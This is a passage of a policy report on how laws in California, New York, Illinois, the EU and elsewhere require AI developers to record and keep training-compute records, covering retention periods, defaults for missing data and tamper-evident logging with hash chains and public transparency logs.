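Under SB 813, California will designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or "to undergo a covered AI audit". The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. If a verification organisation redacts its annual report to the state, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

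AB 1405 has the longest retention period of these US laws, but it applies to auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must keep for at least ten years the reports they give to clients and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of the results". The law exempts licensed accountants from some of its other rules, but not from this one. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

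An auditor that recalculated a developer's compute from token logs would need those logs, or at least the totals taken from them, to show how it reached its result. AB 1405 could therefore preserve a copy of some training records outside the developer's control, but only if the developer chooses to have an audit, which California doesn't require, and the audit covers compute.

The auditor's report must also describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. An auditor who found that the chip readings for the first 40 days of a run were missing would have to disclose the gap if it was material, but the law has no penalty for a developer that deleted the readings.

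### New York's RAISE Act

The amended RAISE Act doesn't require developers to document their compute or keep the supporting records. Descriptions written before the March 2026 amendment can be misleading because they list stricter duties.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a yearly independent audit, with the report kept for the life of the model plus five years. It also says state authorities could see unredacted documents about the developer's safety protocol. PYMNTS mentions a duty to keep detailed testing records.

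As amended, New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York no longer requires an audit, and Latham & Watkins (2026) find no counterpart in either state to the audit that Illinois requires. Developers that redact a published document must still keep the unredacted information for five years, as in California.

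Large developers must also send New York's Department of Financial Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the department agrees to another schedule, according to Davis Polk. A new office in the department can make rules under the Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Rulemaking is probably the easiest way for the state to add a record-keeping duty, although a developer might dispute whether the office's power covers such a duty.

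### Illinois and its annual audit

Illinois comes closest to letting an outsider check training compute. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. The act requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028, but only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The law doesn't require developers to document compute. Starting in 2027, a large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, as well as "all the information required by the Agency", so the agency could perhaps add a compute figure to its form. A company that fails to correct false information in the statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

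The Illinois law gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly doesn't mention training records, so access to them depends on whether they are reasonably necessary for the audit.

There is a good argument that the audit requires compute records. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirement for a transparency report on each new frontier model. To find missing reports, the auditor has to know which models passed 10^26 operations. If a developer says that a model took 9 × 10^25, the auditor can test this only with token counts or GPU-hours. The developer could reply that the audit is about its safety framework and that its own list of frontier models is enough, but then the auditor would have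 no independent way to check the list.

The developer's framework must explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. If that test is the amount of extra training compute, the auditor also needs records of that compute to check whether the developer followed its own rule.

Like the European Commission's requests for information, the right of access doesn't oblige the developer to keep anything. The first audit would come at least 14 months after a training run that ends in October 2026.

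To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". The auditor could therefore examine a complete scheduler log and leave without a copy. The audit report must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, so a later investigator could learn from it that the log existed in 2028, but not what it contained.

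These restrictions could conflict with AB 1405 if an auditor used the same work for audits in both states. California requires the auditor to keep the evidence for ten years, but Illinois lets the developer stop the auditor from taking any. The auditor could keep its own calculations, though a developer that banned notes could prevent that too.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Here, "a frontier model" could mean the audited model or any frontier model the developer still offers. The public, the agency and the Attorney General get a redacted version.

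**Penalties.** Violations that carry penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, include failing to publish a required document, failing to have an audit, and breaking the developer's own framework. They do not include failing to keep the audit report or the unredacted information. A developer that promised in its framework to keep its training logs for five years could still be penalized for deleting them, which gives developers a reason not to make that promise.

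### US federal rules, past and present

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to provide "information, reports, or records" about their training activities, among other subjects. Until the department set its own criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order didn't say how long companies had to keep the records.

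In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to report if they were carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report any computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast connections between its machines.

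The cluster reports could have helped a regulator check training compute, because they would have given it the number and type of chips before anyone questioned the company's compute figure. A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, and at Meta's 41 percent utilisation it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never made the rule final.

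President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). None of these is a commitment to keep training records, although an external auditor might ask to see some.

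### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models that reach a threshold of cumulative training compute and meet other conditions. The decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

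A Korean developer therefore has to count its compute, but the safety duties concern the risks rather than the count. The Act also requires companies to keep documents about their safety measures for "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring. Like the EU's rules for high-risk systems, this duty wouldn't cover training run logs.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold. When the authorities inspect a service, its provider must explain the source, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The Measures don't require providers to keep records of compute or the number of tokens processed.

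China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep logs of network operation and security for at least six months. These logs might show that a training cluster was active, but not how much computation its chips did.

The United Kingdom has no law that requires developers of large models to document training compute or keep training records. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies that make them.

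### The rules compared

| Text | Threshold | What someone must record or keep | Period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | Public, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | None | Verification organisations' unredacted reports | 5 years | State agency and legislature, with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | None | Auditors' reports and the evidence for their results | At least 10 years | The audited company receives the report; the state may obtain information when it investigates an auditor |
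| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 operations | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | Public, with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315, published documents | 10^26 operations | Unredacted versions | 5 years | Auditor in full; public with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315, audit report | 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Unredacted report | Deployment plus 5 years | Public and state, with redactions |
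| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and proposed rule (never final) | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Reports on training activities and clusters | None | Federal government |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None reported | No reported commitment on training records | None reported | External auditor |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with other conditions | Results of risk management | None for training logs | Ministry of Science and ICT |
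| China's Interim Measures | None | Explanations of training data and algorithms, on request | None for training logs | Supervising authorities |
| United Kingdom | None | No requirement | None | Nobody by right |

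## How long records must last, and what follows when they are missing

The date a retention period ends depends on which event starts it and how many years it lasts. Laws and codes usually state the number of years clearly, but the starting event can change the end date just as much.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January 2026, uses it only inside the company for two years, releases it in January 2028 and withdraws it in January 2033. The table shows how a ten-year retention period applies to this model and to one that the developer never releases.

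| Clock starts at | Records must last until | If the developer never releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | January 2036 | January 2036 |
| Release | January 2038 | The clock never starts |
| Withdrawal | January 2043 | The clock never starts |

Starting the ten-year retention period at the end of training gives every model a start date. But in this example, two of the ten years pass before anyone outside the company can use the model, and only three remain after it is withdrawn. Many developers also keep training a model after release, so the end of training may be hard to date. A separate retention period for each training stage would solve this.

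If the ten-year retention period starts at release, it doesn't cover the two years of internal use. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must have their documentation ready only when they place a model on the market, so a developer could delete its chip readings during internal use and later write the documentation from a summary. To prevent this, a rule has to require developers to keep records from the day they are made, even if the ten years start later.

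Starting the retention period at withdrawal covers the model's whole commercial life, but not every model has a clear withdrawal date. A developer that publishes a model's weights can remove its own download page, but other people keep their copies.

If a developer never releases a model, a rule to keep records "for ten years after release" creates no duty, while a rule to keep them "until ten years after release" creates one that never ends. This matters in California, where large developers must report on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

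The Euratom safeguards regulation requires operators to keep their records for as long as the nuclear material is in the installation and for at least five years after it has gone. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to keep training records for as long as it holds the weights, plus a fixed number of years. This rule would apply equally to released, internal and abandoned models.

Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would have kept earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after a model's withdrawal. In the final text, the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the ten years run from the model's release. This gives signatories a fixed end date but shortens the period by however long the model stays on the market.

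### Ten years of records and up to eighteen years of fines

Records should last at least as long as an authority can act on them. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission has five years to fine a provider of a general-purpose model, counted from the day of the conduct. If the conduct continues or the provider repeats it, the five years start when it stops.

The five years start again if the Commission takes certain steps, such as requesting information or access to evaluate the model, issuing an invitation to a structured dialogue, or opening proceedings. Restarts can't extend the period beyond ten years in total, not counting any time the EU's Court of Justice spends considering the Commission's decision.

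A provider might understate its training compute in the technical documentation and leave the error there for the eight years the model is on the market.

| Years after release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 | The provider withdraws the model, and the five years start |
| 10 | The Code's retention duty ends |
| 13 | The Commission's power to fine ends, if it has taken no step that restarts the period |
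| 18 | The power ends even with restarts, unless a court case has extended it |

The Commission could still impose a fine for at least three years after the provider became free to delete its old documentation. If the Commission sent a request for information in year 12, it could impose a fine until year 17, and a second request in year 16 would extend that only to year 18.

The example assumes that the infringement lasts as long as the model is on the market. This is the natural reading, because Article 53 requires providers to keep the documentation up to date. If the provider corrected the figure in year 3, the Commission could act until year 8, or as late as year 13 if the limitation period restarts.

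The Code's ten years are therefore enough only for models with a short commercial life, which means up to five years on the market if the documentation is wrong throughout and the Commission takes no step. In this example, the draft's ten years from withdrawal would have ended in year 18, exactly when the Commission's power to fine runs out.

Two other provisions could make records useful even later. Giving the Commission a misleading answer is a separate infringement, so an answer given in year 12 could lead to a fine until year 17 or beyond. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a provider has reason to keep its logs after an investigation ends.

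A request in year 9 would put a copy of the documentation in the Commission's own files before the retention duty ends.

### Periods in other fields

Other industries keep records for between 3 and 30 years.

| Field | Who keeps the records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU emissions trading | Operators of plants and aircraft | At least 10 years |
| Nuclear material, Euratom | Operators of installations | While the material is present, plus at least 5 years |
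| Nuclear material, UK plan | Operators of installations | 30 years, up from 5 |
| Pesticides, EU | Producers and traders | At least 5 years |
| Pesticides, EU | Professional users | At least 3 years |

The emissions trading rule is the closest model for training compute because it covers the data behind the declaration. An operator must archive monitoring data that is good enough for a verifier to check its annual emissions report. An equivalent rule for AI would cover token logs and scheduler entries as well as the compute figure.

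The UK government wants nuclear records kept for the longer period so that comprehensive data exist if a problem arises, according to its *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026). It planned to make the change from July 2026. Seven of the eleven organisations that commented on the change agreed with it, and several asked what to do about records they had already destroyed. The government replied that the duty would cover only records that still existed when the change took effect.

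The EU's pesticide law, *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), sets different retention periods for different record holders. AI rules could do the same by requiring developers to keep token logs for longer than cloud companies keep usage reports. The UK nuclear plan similarly leaves carriers' duties unchanged, because operators already hold the same records.

Keeping records of training compute for thirty years would be hard to justify. Nuclear material stays dangerous, whereas a model that is among the most capable today is unlikely to be so in ten years. It would be easier to justify keeping the records for as long as the model is on the market, plus the ten years in which the Commission might impose a fine. Cost is not a strong objection for most of the records, since the chip readings from a large run fit on one hard disk. Checkpoints cost more to store, so a developer could reasonably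 keep them for a shorter time.

### What a gap should mean

A duty to keep records has little effect if nothing happens when records are missing. A regulator could fine the developer, assume that the missing records were unfavourable to it, or use a fixed value in place of the missing data.

Fining a provider for missing records is simple, but it requires a duty to keep them. Under Article 101, set out in the European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the AI Act or fails to comply with a request for information. Providers have no duty to keep chip readings, so one that deleted them before receiving a request has probably not infringed the Act.

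The size of the fine also matters, because a developer could save money by deleting logs that would prove a serious infringement and paying a small fine instead. The US programme for limiting power plant emissions addresses a similar problem by setting its penalty well above the cost of complying. In 2004, the owners of four generating units paid about $1.4 million for emitting 465 tons more sulfur dioxide than their permits covered. Buying permits for those tons would have cost $139,500, according to Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*.

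Even a large fine doesn't tell the regulator how much compute the developer used.

An **adverse inference** is an assumption that missing evidence would have counted against the party that should have kept it. Courts sometimes draw one when somebody has destroyed documents. If the Commission did the same, it would presume that a provider with no logs had crossed 10^25 FLOP.

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 has no such rule for missing records. Under the closest provision, the Commission may treat a document as containing no business secrets if a company claims that it does but doesn't justify the claim. The Commission also needn't consider observations that arrive after its deadline, so a provider that finds its logs late may not be able to rely on them.

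An adverse inference suits deliberate destruction, but the regulator has to find out why the records are missing, which may be as hard as establishing the compute figure. The inference also gives only a yes or no answer, which doesn't help a company that needs the figure to work out whether it used more than a third of the original compute.

Under a conservative default, the regulator publishes a rule in advance for replacing missing data with figures unfavourable to the company. The regulator can then assign the company a compute total without anyone having to prove the company's motive.

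### How the US fills gaps in emissions data

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses conservative defaults to fill gaps in power plants' emissions data. It adopted the rule that sets them, Part 75, in 1993 and last revised it in 2008, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). Plants monitor their emissions continuously and need one permit, called an allowance, for each ton of SO2 they emit. If missing data counted as zero, a plant could save money by switching off its monitor.

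The rule depends on the length of the gap and the monitor's availability, roughly the share of operating hours with valid readings. The SO2 values come from *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
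| 95 percent or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 90 to 95 percent | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90 to 95 percent | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
| 80 to 90 percent | Any | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80 percent | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

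Recent readings are those from the last 720 hours of valid monitoring. A plant's maximum potential concentration is an upper limit, whatever the plant actually emitted. A plant with no earlier valid readings also has to use the maximum, according to the eCFR.

For oxygen readings used to calculate a plant's heat input, the rule uses low values instead of high ones, because a low oxygen reading makes the calculated heat input higher.

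Plants rarely have to use these values. EPA (2021) found that 99.4 percent of the hourly data from 181 million operating hours between 2015 and 2019 was measured. Schakenbach and colleagues credit the missing-data rules and strict quality checks for the good data, but they worked for the agency that runs the programme, and the figures don't show how much data would have been missing without the rules. Still, the rules give plants a clear incentive to avoid missing data, since every overstated ton uses up an allowance that the plant could have sold.

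### The same rule for missing utilisation data

Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,192 H100 GPUs for 25 days. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could do 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. They averaged 40 percent of that peak, so the true total is 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

The scheduler entries survive, but some of the utilisation readings are missing. The remaining readings average 40 percent, the 95th percentile is 44 percent and the highest is 46 percent. The table applies the Part 75 tiers to a single gap, with availability measured over the run and the chips' peak as the maximum potential value.

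| Readings lost | Availability | Utilisation assumed for the gap | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 98 percent | 40 percent | 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 days | 92 percent | 44 percent | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4 days | 84 percent | 46 percent | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 days | 60 percent | 100 percent | 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All 25 days | 0 percent | 100 percent | 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP |

Short gaps barely change the result, but the ten-day gap puts the model over the threshold. A developer would have that gap if it left Prometheus on its default 15-day retention setting and did not copy the readings until the last day of the run.

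A default of 100 percent of theoretical peak is too harsh, because no training run reaches it. In practice, H100s reach at most about 80 percent of peak on matrix multiplication. With a default of 80 percent, the ten-day gap gives 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and losing all the records gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The default should be at least as high as any real run could achieve, and 80 percent is high enough. If the default were 50 percent, which the European Commission assumes in its examples, a developer whose chips had averaged 56 percent would get a lower compute figure by deleting its readings.

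The current EU guidelines have no default for missing readings, so the provider chooses the utilisation itself. In the example, a provider that lost all its readings and assumed 30 percent would report 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could challenge that assumption but would have no measurements to prove it wrong.

A default for AI would differ from the power plant rule in two important ways.

- It would create an incentive only near a threshold. A power plant pays for every extra ton, but a developer at 5 × 10^25 FLOP already has all the EU's systemic-risk duties, so an overestimate costs it nothing.
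- A high figure sometimes helps a company. Suppose another developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP modifying the example model. That is 57 percent of the true original compute, so it becomes a provider in its own right. Against the default figure of 1.4 × 10^25, it is only 29 percent, which is below the one-third limit. The rule would need a low default for this purpose, just as Part 75 uses low oxygen readings.

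Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting* shows that the EU already requires operators with missing carbon emissions data to use "conservative surrogate data". An operator sets out its estimation method in a written procedure. If it has no such procedure, it must write one and submit the change to its monitoring plan for approval.

The Commission might be able to introduce a similar default for missing compute data through the AI Act's delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate compute. A provider could object that such a default is a penalty rather than a method of calculation. The objection would be weaker if the default applied only when the provider had no better evidence.

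### Honest losses

Defaults treat a developer whose disk failed the same as one that deleted its logs on purpose. The power plant programme has this problem. A testing company sometimes makes a mistake in a plant's monitor test and doesn't tell the plant until weeks later. If the plant turns out to have failed, it has to use missing-data procedures that Schakenbach and colleagues themselves call "punitive", even though the contractor made the mistake. An AI developer could be in the same position if its experiment tracker shut down or its cloud company lost a database.

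This is partly because the tiers are lenient when little data is missing. About 35 percent of the power plant hours with substitute data fell into the group that EPA considers unlikely to overstate emissions. But 42 percent fell into the group most likely to overstate them, so the harsher tiers do apply in practice.

Developers could also use other evidence to avoid the default. Under Part 75, a plant with pollution controls can use a lower value if it shows that they were working properly during the gap, and the programme has a petition process for unusual cases. A developer that has lost its utilisation readings but kept its token log and configuration can still calculate its compute from the architecture, so it should not need a default. Power readings showing that the chips ran normally during the gap could justify using the highest recorded utilisation instead of the maximum.

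A default also needn't lead to a fine, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. A developer that lost its records honestly would have to accept the higher compute figure and the safety duties that come with it, but would not be punished for the loss. Those duties are still expensive, so the developer may feel that the difference is slight.

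If missing records have no consequences, a developer that deletes unfavourable logs does better than an honest one that keeps them. A second copy of the records costs very little, so it is reasonable for the developer, rather than the public, to bear the risk of losing them. This argument holds only if developers know the rule before the training run starts, so it would not justify applying a default to records deleted before there was a duty to keep them.

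### Models released before August 2025

Developers trained many models before the EU's rules applied, and some may have lost records from that time. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they also don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible for past actions, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and their summary of training content.

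This leniency is stated only for training data. A provider that has lost its token log for a 2024 model must still give a compute figure by August 2027, unless the open-source exemption applies. It can estimate the figure from whatever records survive, such as GPU-hours on an old invoice, and must document its assumptions. The guidelines also say the AI Office will help providers of older models, so a provider with serious gaps would benefit from raising them before the deadline.

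Counting the ten years from release also shortens the time for which providers must keep records of these models. For a model released in July 2024, three of the ten years will have passed by the 2027 deadline, and the AI Act does not require the provider to keep anything before then.

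## Records that show whether they have been altered

A developer required to keep records for ten years could still edit them during that time. A record is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect any later change. Ordinary computer storage can't make a record tamper-proof, meaning impossible to change, because whoever controls the machine can replace its disk.

An unaltered record may still be wrong. A record is authentic if it came from the machine or person it names, and true if its contents are correct. A utilisation log can be unaltered and authentic but still false, for example if the monitoring software left out half the chips.

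### Eight scheduler entries

Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,192 H100 GPUs, which average 40 percent of their peak 16-bit performance. The job restarts seven times, so the scheduler writes eight entries.

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 130 | 96 | 118 | 104 | 120 | 112 | 90 | 130 |

The 900 hours come to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold for systemic risk. If somebody later changed entry 5 from 120 hours to 20, the total would drop to 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold.

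The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If an outsider holds the hash of entry 5, the developer can't pass off the 20-hour version as the original. But a real log may have millions of entries, so it is easier to give the outsider one hash that covers them all.

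A hash chain shows whether records have been altered because each hash is computed from a record joined with the previous hash.

- c1 = H(a fixed starting value, entry 1)
- c2 = H(c1, entry 2)
- and so on, up to c8 = H(c7, entry 8)

The last hash, c8, depends on all eight entries and their order. Changing entry 5 changes c5, c6, c7 and c8. But an investigator checking only entry 5 against c8 needs c4 and entries 5 through 8.

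A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. The developer hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, and then works upwards:

- h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
- h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

To prove that entry 5 belongs to the log, the developer hands over the entry and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The investigator then does the following:

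1. Hash entry 5 to get h5.
2. Combine h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. Combine h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root that the outsider holds.

If entry 5 had been 20 hours instead of 120, the result would not match. For a log of a million entries, the path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The investigator never sees the other entries, but scheduler entries are so short that somebody who has h6 could try every plausible number of hours until one matched. Adding a random number to each entry prevents this.

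The tree can also show that a growing log still contains its old entries. An outsider who received h1234 as the root after the fourth entry can later get h5678 from the developer and combine the two. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, credits Haber and Stornetta with the chain and Crosby and Wallach with trees that give short proofs of this kind.

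Neither method stores the entries themselves. If the developer loses entry 5, its hash can't bring it back.

### Who holds the last hash

A developer that controls both the log and its hashes can rewrite both. In the example, it could change entry 5 to 20 hours and recalculate c5 to c8 in a fraction of a second, and the new chain would pass every check.

In its simplest form, the audit-trail design by Ojewale and colleagues has this weakness. They published a small program library that links log entries in a SHA-256 chain, and a verifier that recalculates the chain from the log file. The verifier can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, as they claim, only if the auditor got the last hash from someone other than the developer. Otherwise, the developer could delete the last three entries of an eight-entry log, and the remaining five would still form a valid chain. The full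 design offers outside timestamps or a ledger run by a neutral party as options.

An older technique, which NovaFabric attributes to Schneier and Kelsey, protects entries written before an intruder takes over the machine. It doesn't help much against a developer that has controlled the machine from the first entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging design for AI agents, raises a similar objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. CloudTrail provides hashes for checking the logs, but the customer has to trust Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

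RFC 3161, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how to get a timestamp from an outside authority. The developer sends a hash to the authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The authority never sees the record. If the developer gets a timestamp for c8 on the day the run ends, it can't get one with the same date for a chain it rewrites two years later. In the EU, a timestamp from an officially approved authority carries a legal presumption that its date is accurate.

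The authority doesn't have to publish a list of the hashes it has signed. A developer could therefore get timestamps for a true log and a false one on the same day, and later show only the false one.

**Public append-only logs.** A public log makes this trick easier to notice because everyone can see all its entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates, which are the signed files that let a browser check which site it has reached. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested.

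The IETF's SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) applies the idea to other signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The statement can be encrypted, so a developer could register a token count without disclosing it.

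Statements about the same thing can share an identifier, called the subject, which lets an investigator look them all up. If a developer registered two versions of a log under the same subject, the investigator would find both. The developer could still hide one by registering it under a different subject, so a search by subject can't show that the records are complete.

**Witnesses.** The log's operator could also cheat by showing one version of the log to the developer and another to the regulator, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. Independent witnesses make this much harder. Each witness stores the last root it received and signs a new one only after checking that it extends the old one. If the regulator accepts only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator would need their help to maintain two versions.

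The table shows whether an investigator could notice each kind of cheating, assuming the developer lodged its hashes before it cheated.

| What the developer does | Chain it keeps itself | Outside timestamp | Public log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits one entry and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits an entry and recalculates the chain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the last entries | No | Only if the investigator knows of a later timestamp | Yes |
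| Prepares two versions and shows one | No | No | Yes, if both have the same subject |
| Records a false reading in the first place | No | No | No |

### Where the standards stand

RFC 3161 has been a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, since 2001. Certificate Transparency is used across the web, although the IETF has published it only as an experimental specification.

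SCITT is newer. Its architecture, by Birkholz and colleagues, became a Proposed Standard (RFC 9943) in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the specification for how programs communicate with a transparency service was in the final editing queue in late November 2026. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and the working group had just posted a first draft of a second format.

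The IETF also lists 39 related documents, most of them proposals from individuals. Many concern records of what AI agents do, and none of the titles refers to training compute. Anyone can submit such a proposal, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

RFC 9943 covers only software supply chains, for simplicity, but allows for other uses. A developer could therefore register the root of its scheduler log with a SCITT service, but no standard specifies which training records to register or how often.

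### Write-once storage and Rule 17a-4

Write-once storage lets a computer save a record and read it any number of times, but not change or erase it before a set date. A hash can reveal that a record was changed, but it can't prevent someone from changing or deleting it. Write-once storage doesn't stop anyone from saving a false record, however.

From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers, to use write-once storage for the electronic records they had to keep. The SEC intended the rule to be neutral about technology but had optical disks in mind, as it explained in the Federal Register (2022). It had to reinterpret the rule in 2003 to allow other storage if hardware and software together prevented changes, and again in 2019 to allow software alone.

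Many firms ran a second system only to satisfy the rule. Their working systems changed with every trade, while the write-once system held snapshots that were hard to search. One commenter told the SEC that its write-once system was expensive and had no other use. Even the SEC's staff normally asked for records from the working systems, unless they suspected somebody had altered them.

In October 2022, the SEC voted to let firms keep an audit trail instead. The trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also contain enough information to re-create the original record. FINRA, the industry body that supervises broker-dealers, publishes the current text of the rule in *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*.

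Trade associations had asked for an even looser rule, like the one for futures trading, which requires only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted "a specific and testable outcome". An examiner can test the audit trail by picking an altered record and asking for the original, but has no equally clear way to test whether controls are appropriate.

AI rules should therefore prescribe an outcome instead of a technology. A law that named SHA-256 or a particular blockchain would become outdated, as the optical-disk rule did. A law could instead require that an outsider be able to detect any change made to a record more than a day after the event it describes. Regulators could test this regardless of what software the developer used.

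Such a rule would also have to name the records it covers. The SEC's audit trail requirement applies only to the final records required by its rules, such as a firm's daily list of trades, not to updates made during the day. If an AI rule covered only "the compute record", a developer could treat the monthly total as the final record and the token log as a draft.

One drawback of the 2022 change is that a firm that chooses the audit trail no longer needs the separate write-once copy that staff would have asked for if they suspected alteration. The rule doesn't require hashes or an outside copy of the trail, so a firm that controls the software could in principle change a record and its audit trail together. In securities trading, the other party to each trade has its own record, which can expose a broker-dealer's altered one. A training run on the developer's own cluster has no other party,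 so an AI rule based on Rule 17a-4 should also require the developer to deposit hashes outside the company.

Rule 17a-4 may change again. It is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026, and some firms hope for lighter requirements, according to WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?*

The EU's Code of Practice is weaker than either version of Rule 17a-4. Measure 1.3 covers only unintended alterations, so signatories could comply with backups and access permissions. Neither would reveal that a manager had told an engineer to change a compute figure from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24. The European Commission's text also encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards. A signatory could cite this as a reason to use timestamps or a public log, but it isn't required to use either.

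### False, late and outdated records

Hashes can show that a reading was changed after it was logged, but not that it was wrong when it was logged. Suppose the scheduler's settings list four GPUs per server when each server has eight. All eight log entries would then show 4,096 GPUs, and the compute total would be half the true figure. The hashes, signatures and receipts would still be valid. An investigator could find the error only by comparing the log with another record, such as the electricity bill.

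If the scheduler's clock is ten hours fast throughout a job, the recorded start and end times will both be wrong by ten hours, but the duration will be right. If somebody sets the clock back ten hours during a 120-hour job, however, the entry will show 110 hours. An outside timestamp shows the latest time at which an entry could have been written. To show the earliest, the developer can include in the entry a value that nobody could have known in advance, such as the newest root of a public log.

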